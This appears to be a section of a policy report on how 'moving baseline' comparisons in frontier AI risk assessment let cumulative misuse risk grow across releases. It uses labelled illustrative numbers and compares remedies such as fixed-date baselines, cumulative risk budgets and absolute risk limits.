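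Open-weight models do not match closed models at long autonomous work. The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity, where two governments ran the same tests on open and closed models and found large differences. These results bear more on the cyberattack branch of SB 53's definition than on the weapons branch, but a model that plans and carries out long tasks poorly may also be worse at managing a long scientific project.

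The largest unknown is how well open-weight models can help over several weeks, when a person reports what went wrong and the model has to work out why. Written tests cover small pieces of this, and the laboratory trial measured it only for closed models. The gpt-oss study and the institutes' reports also don't measure help with radiological or nuclear weapons, and chemistry gets much less attention than biology. A developer that wants to claim an open-weight model already gives equivalent help of these kinds would have to run the comparison itself, with human participants as well as test questions.

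## The worry that the baseline rises with each release

Open-weight models improve every few months, so a company that measures its closed model against the best one available has a baseline that keeps rising. Many people who study AI risk worry about this, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can recall the weights of a released model.
2. A moving baseline includes each released model and whatever dangerous help it gives.
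3. Companies judge a new model only by what it adds to that baseline.
4. Each addition can be too small to count as material.
5. So the total risk can keep growing without any release ever counting as material.

Few people dispute that released weights cannot be recalled. AISI says that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities poses a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. The fourth premise is the weakest, because it depends on how fast models improve and where someone sets the threshold for a material increase.

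The *International AI Safety Report* describes the result as a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly doesn't notice its water slowly heating. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly argues that companies can judge each model's added risk acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Some industries routinely compare new products with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. This works well for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays level or falls. But a new AI model doesn't remove the old weights from anyone's computer. The transport principle also allows no increase in risk, whereas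 a company using a materiality threshold allows a small increase with each release.

### Five releases in an invented example

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without AI. Each new release adds 4 percentage points, and a rule treats an increase of more than 10 points as material. (All the numbers are invented.)

success after n releases = 5% + (n × 4 points)

| Release | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the fixed 5% baseline |
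|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

No model ever counts as material when compared with the previous release, but the third release does when compared with the fixed baseline. If 1,000 novices attempted the task each year, 50 would succeed without AI and 250 would succeed with the fifth release.

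The size of each step matters as much as the speed of progress. A company that improves its model by 12 points a year exceeds the threshold if it releases the improvement all at once, but not if it releases it in three steps of 4 points. A commenter under *marginal risk is bs* points out this loophole and adds that the effect multiplies with the number of developers, since ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% in a month raise the total by about 10%.

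Increases also compound if the rule limits them by percentage instead of by points. If each release may raise the existing risk by 10%, seven releases could roughly double it. This may be why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to "exponential growth in risk". The paper calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a slippery slope and bad policy.

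### When the two baselines give the same answer

Suppose the second release adds 12 points instead of 4, raising success from 9% to 21%. The increase is material against either baseline, at 12 points above the previous release and 16 above the fixed baseline. A sudden jump can therefore count as material even against a moving baseline. But if the next release adds the usual 4 points, raising success to 25%, the increase is material only against the fixed baseline.

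The two baselines also give the same result if progress stops early. If no later model did better than the second release in the original example, success would stay at 13% and neither comparison would reach 10 points. The worry therefore applies only if models keep getting better at giving dangerous help, in small steps.

A closed developer may compare its model with the best open-weight one rather than with its own last release. Suppose closed models follow the original example and the best open-weight model is always two releases behind. Each closed model is then at most 8 points ahead, so none counts as material. If the open-weight model is three releases behind, every closed model from the third onward is 12 points ahead and counts. As long as both improve at the same pace, the gap stays the same whether total success is 20% or 60%. The answer depends heavily on the lag, and nobody has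 a good estimate of how far open-weight models lag in helping with biological weapons.

### How developers can raise the baseline for one another

A developer can train an open-weight model on a closed model's answers, a technique known as distillation. The closed model's developer then helps, willingly or not, to raise the baseline used to excuse its next model.

In the example, suppose a company's closed model brings success to 17%, while the best open-weight model reaches only 9%. Another developer trains on the closed model's answers and publishes weights that reach 16%. The company's next closed model reaches 21%:

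increase without distillation = 21% − 9% = 12 points

increase with distillation = 21% − 16% = 5 points

The new closed model would have counted as material if nobody had copied the old one.

There is good evidence that developers train open models on closed models' outputs. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these developers, but its accusation suggests that the practice can happen on a very large scale.

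The evidence that distillation transfers dangerous help is much weaker. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style but closed little of the gap on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover. DeepSeek had better results in 2025, reporting that small models became much stronger at mathematics and programming after training on its R1 model's worked solutions. However, R1 was itself an open-weight model, and those results don't cover biology.

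Closed services also refuse many weapons questions, so their answers probably contain little direct help. An open-weight model could still learn to reason and troubleshoot better from harmless examples, then apply those skills to hazardous material from elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured how much this happens. A company that bans distillation and closes the accounts of people who try it isn't exploiting the rule, but it still benefits from a moving baseline when those efforts fail.

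Developers may raise the baseline for each other without copying anything. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the safeguards for an open-weight release to its capability relative to the most capable closed models, with the most intensive testing for a release that exceeds them. If closed developers also compare their models with open-weight ones, each side's progress gives the other a reason to treat its next model as a small step.

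A company could even count competitors' future systems in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether a company should consider the risk it expects from those systems. If companies did, each might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### How strong the evidence for the worry is

The arithmetic behind the argument is sound, but nobody appears to have documented a case in which small increments added up and led a company to release a model it would have held back under a fixed baseline. The warnings are mostly about what could happen. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, write that shifting baselines "may enable" a rise in absolute risk that nobody detects.

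There is better evidence that developers' policies allow the baseline to rise. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. A company that can choose among these after seeing its results has an incentive to choose the one that shows the smallest increase in risk.

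Anthropic's baseline has already risen once. It originally excluded language models, but a later version included the AI models of 2023, at least for new weapons. A footnote in Anthropic's original policy let the company lower a model's required protections if defenses improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because of other companies' language models. Anthropic said this exception was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". SB 53 later drew a similar line between ordinary public sources and foundation models.

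Moving the baseline to the models of 2023 probably added little risk to it. Anthropic judged that year that Claude 2 and similar models didn't yet appear to present significant actual risks of catastrophe through misuse. A company's move to a 2026 baseline would matter more, because the models available then can do much more.

It is also unclear how quickly the total is rising. Open-weight models have clearly become better at cyberattacks, but the laboratory trial with novices could not establish whether AI made them more successful. The steady 4 points in the example illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate of how fast biological risk is growing.

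### Where a rising baseline could affect decisions

SB 53's exclusion leaves little room for the baseline to rise with each release, because a foundation model can't serve as the public source. Republished model output is a small loophole, since each release gives people another tool for producing web pages that may count as public sources.

The but-for reading of "materially contribute" would have a much larger effect, because every capable open-weight release can lower the number of attacks that depend on the developer's own model.

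Some developers' frameworks use wording that may automatically add each new open-weight release to the baseline. In Amazon's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, the test is uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". That wording could include open-weight models, although its only example is internet search.

Competitors' releases can also weaken a company's safeguards even when its measure of danger is fixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify deployment decisions by comparison with competitors, and scores the company lower on its definition of tolerable risk as a result.

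A test in the federal texts of whether help is "publicly available" would write the rising baseline into law, because every open-weight release would expand what counts as available. In the EU, Williams and colleagues think the Code of Practice appears to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to secure its weights. Relaxing security on this basis is easier to defend than weakening a weapons filter, because a thief gains little from stealing weights that are no better than free ones.

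### What defenders of a moving baseline can reply

A higher baseline may be accurate. In the example, a novice with the best downloadable model succeeds 21% of the time after four releases. If the fifth release raises this to 25%, blocking it would prevent only the last 4 percentage points of the increase, and an official who claimed it would prevent all 20 would be wrong.

This reply is correct about a decision on one release, but it doesn't justify using the same test for every release. A rule adopted at the start to cover all five releases could have prevented the whole 20-point increase. If officials apply the test separately each time, they see only five 4-point increases and never consider the total. Because publication is permanent, they should consider the total before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes a tiered approach in which a developer must show that a model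 is safe before releasing it more openly.

The objection to a moving baseline is weaker for closed models, because a closed release doesn't permanently raise the baseline unless somebody copies its abilities into published weights.

Marginal figures can also be small because the total is already very high. The discussion under *marginal risk is bs* includes an example with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of going wrong. If going wrong means causing a disaster, then:

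chance of a disaster with all three = 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 99.2%

chance with only two = 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

The third developer adds just 3.2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, although it would have an 80% chance of causing one if it were the only developer. Each of the three could make the same calculation and call its contribution small.

Defenders have a better case against keeping an old baseline forever. Suppose that, after the fifth release, a small company offers a model with which only 17% of novices succeed. The model is worse than what people can already download, but it counts as material because that success rate is 12 points above the fixed baseline. Heavy safeguards on it would burden honest users and prevent almost nothing. Eventually nearly every useful model might count as material, and the test would no longer distinguish the models that need the most attention.

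An old baseline also becomes difficult to test. Researchers can bar a control group from using chatbots, but its members will still know what they learned from using them before. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and ordinary web pages contain model-written text. A careful laboratory can recreate some of the conditions of 2021, but the comparison becomes less natural each year.

Total risk can also stay level while models help novices get better at a dangerous task, if vaccines, DNA screening or software security improve fast enough. AISI points out that the lag between closed and open models gives cyber defenders time to prepare. This is a reason to measure defenses as well as the help models give, but comparing two models' answers measures neither defenses nor total risk.

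### Four ways to stop the baseline from rising unnoticed

The main proposals measure different things, so one may work well for disclosure and badly for deciding whether to restrict a model.

| Remedy | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Help beyond the tools of a chosen year | The comparison becomes artificial and hard to test | What a new model adds to today's tools |
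| Non-AI sources only | Help beyond current books, websites and equipment | Testers must separate AI from ordinary tools | What a new model adds to other models |
| Cumulative accounting | Growth in available help across all releases | Somebody must track every developer | Danger that existed before the count began |
| Absolute risk limit | The total probability and severity of harm | Rare catastrophes are very hard to estimate | Which developer should act |

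#### A fixed date

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* says fixed historical baselines provide consistency and clear benchmarks but could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Marginal assessments respond better to changing conditions but may allow what the group calls "risk creep". The report does not choose between the two approaches, but suggests that companies might benefit from using the same one.

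A fixed baseline date works only if the company doesn't move it. Suppose the company in the original example updates its baseline after every second release, first to 13% and then to 21%. No model is more than 8 points above the current baseline, so none counts as material. A company could present each update as routine modernization and still produce the result the fixed date was supposed to prevent.

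Using a baseline from a fixed date can also attribute other progress to AI. If 5% of novices could succeed without AI on that date and a better textbook would now raise that to 8%, a model that brings success to 17% still shows a 12-point increase over the old baseline. Three of those points could have come from the textbook.

#### Non-AI sources only

A baseline of current non-AI sources would include the new textbook, so the same model would show an increase of 9 points and fall below the line. New AI releases don't directly change this baseline, though it can still move. SB 53's exclusion and Meta's "net new" test both take roughly this approach.

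*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a whole attack scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. This works best for crimes with a long record, such as cyberattacks. Successful biological attacks are so rare that the baseline estimate will be much less certain.

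A non-AI baseline can't answer every question about a particular release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends comparisons without AI, but accepts that comparing a new language model with others could be valuable for assessing its marginal risk. It opposes letting that comparison decide whether the next release is acceptable. A company could report both figures, so that readers could see when a release adds little risk compared with other models but the total increase over the non-AI baseline is large.

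#### Cumulative accounting

Cumulative accounting sets a single budget for all releases together. With a budget of 10 points, the first two releases in the example use 8, and the third exceeds the budget. This gives the same answer as the fixed baseline, but it makes explicit that the releases cause the problem together. It may also be unfair to the third developer, which adds no more than either of the first two and may differ only in having finished later.

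Adding up companies' reported increments would give the wrong total. If two companies published nearly identical models in the same week and each reported a rise from 13% to 17%, the increments would add up to 8 points, although novices had gained only 4. The sum could also be too low if people combined models with different strengths. Whoever tracks the total therefore has to test what people can do with everything available.

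That would probably require a regulator or another body with access to several companies' models. Ziosi and colleagues still list sensitivity to accumulated risk across the industry as an open problem, and assign it to developers, evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organizations. *CENTRY* (2026) develops a "risk budget", but divides it among the components of one AI system rather than among successive releases by different companies. The commenter who described the small-steps loophole suggested capping the rate at which marginal risk may increase, but hadn't seen anyone propose it. Such a cap would slow the growth of total risk, but the total could still become unacceptable unless the cap eventually fell to zero.

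#### An absolute risk limit

An absolute limit would set how much total risk is acceptable, whatever other tools exist. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators need a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal analysis safely. A small increase in risk may then be acceptable when the total is low but unacceptable when it is near the limit.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifies the number of deaths or amount of damage but gives no probability.

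*Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's early policy by the think tank IAPS, recommends limits based on what other industries tolerate for accidents with many deaths. It cites a survey of maximum tolerated frequencies for events that kill at least 1,000 people, which range from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. These limits differ by a factor of up to a million, so borrowing one from another industry would still leave a large political choice.

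IAPS wants the limit to apply to the absolute increase in risk above a baseline, rather than the percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the same distinction, noting that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It generally favors measuring the added risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, so an absolute measure can still account for the baseline. But if each new model resets that baseline, total risk can keep growing even if each increase stays within the limit.

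Companies have done little to set such limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that their early policies lacked well-defined risk tolerances and quantitative assessments. This is partly excusable, because a precise limit is of little use if honest estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend on context, and that there is too little evidence to estimate them well.

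Strict limits can also discourage honesty. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the old thresholds could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. An outside assessor would reduce this problem, but companies would still have a reason to dispute every estimate near the limit.

Even a reliable estimate of the total wouldn't settle who has to reduce it. If several companies together exceed the limit, each can argue that another should act first, and a company that stops alone may have little effect. Enforcing the limit would require someone with authority over all of them.
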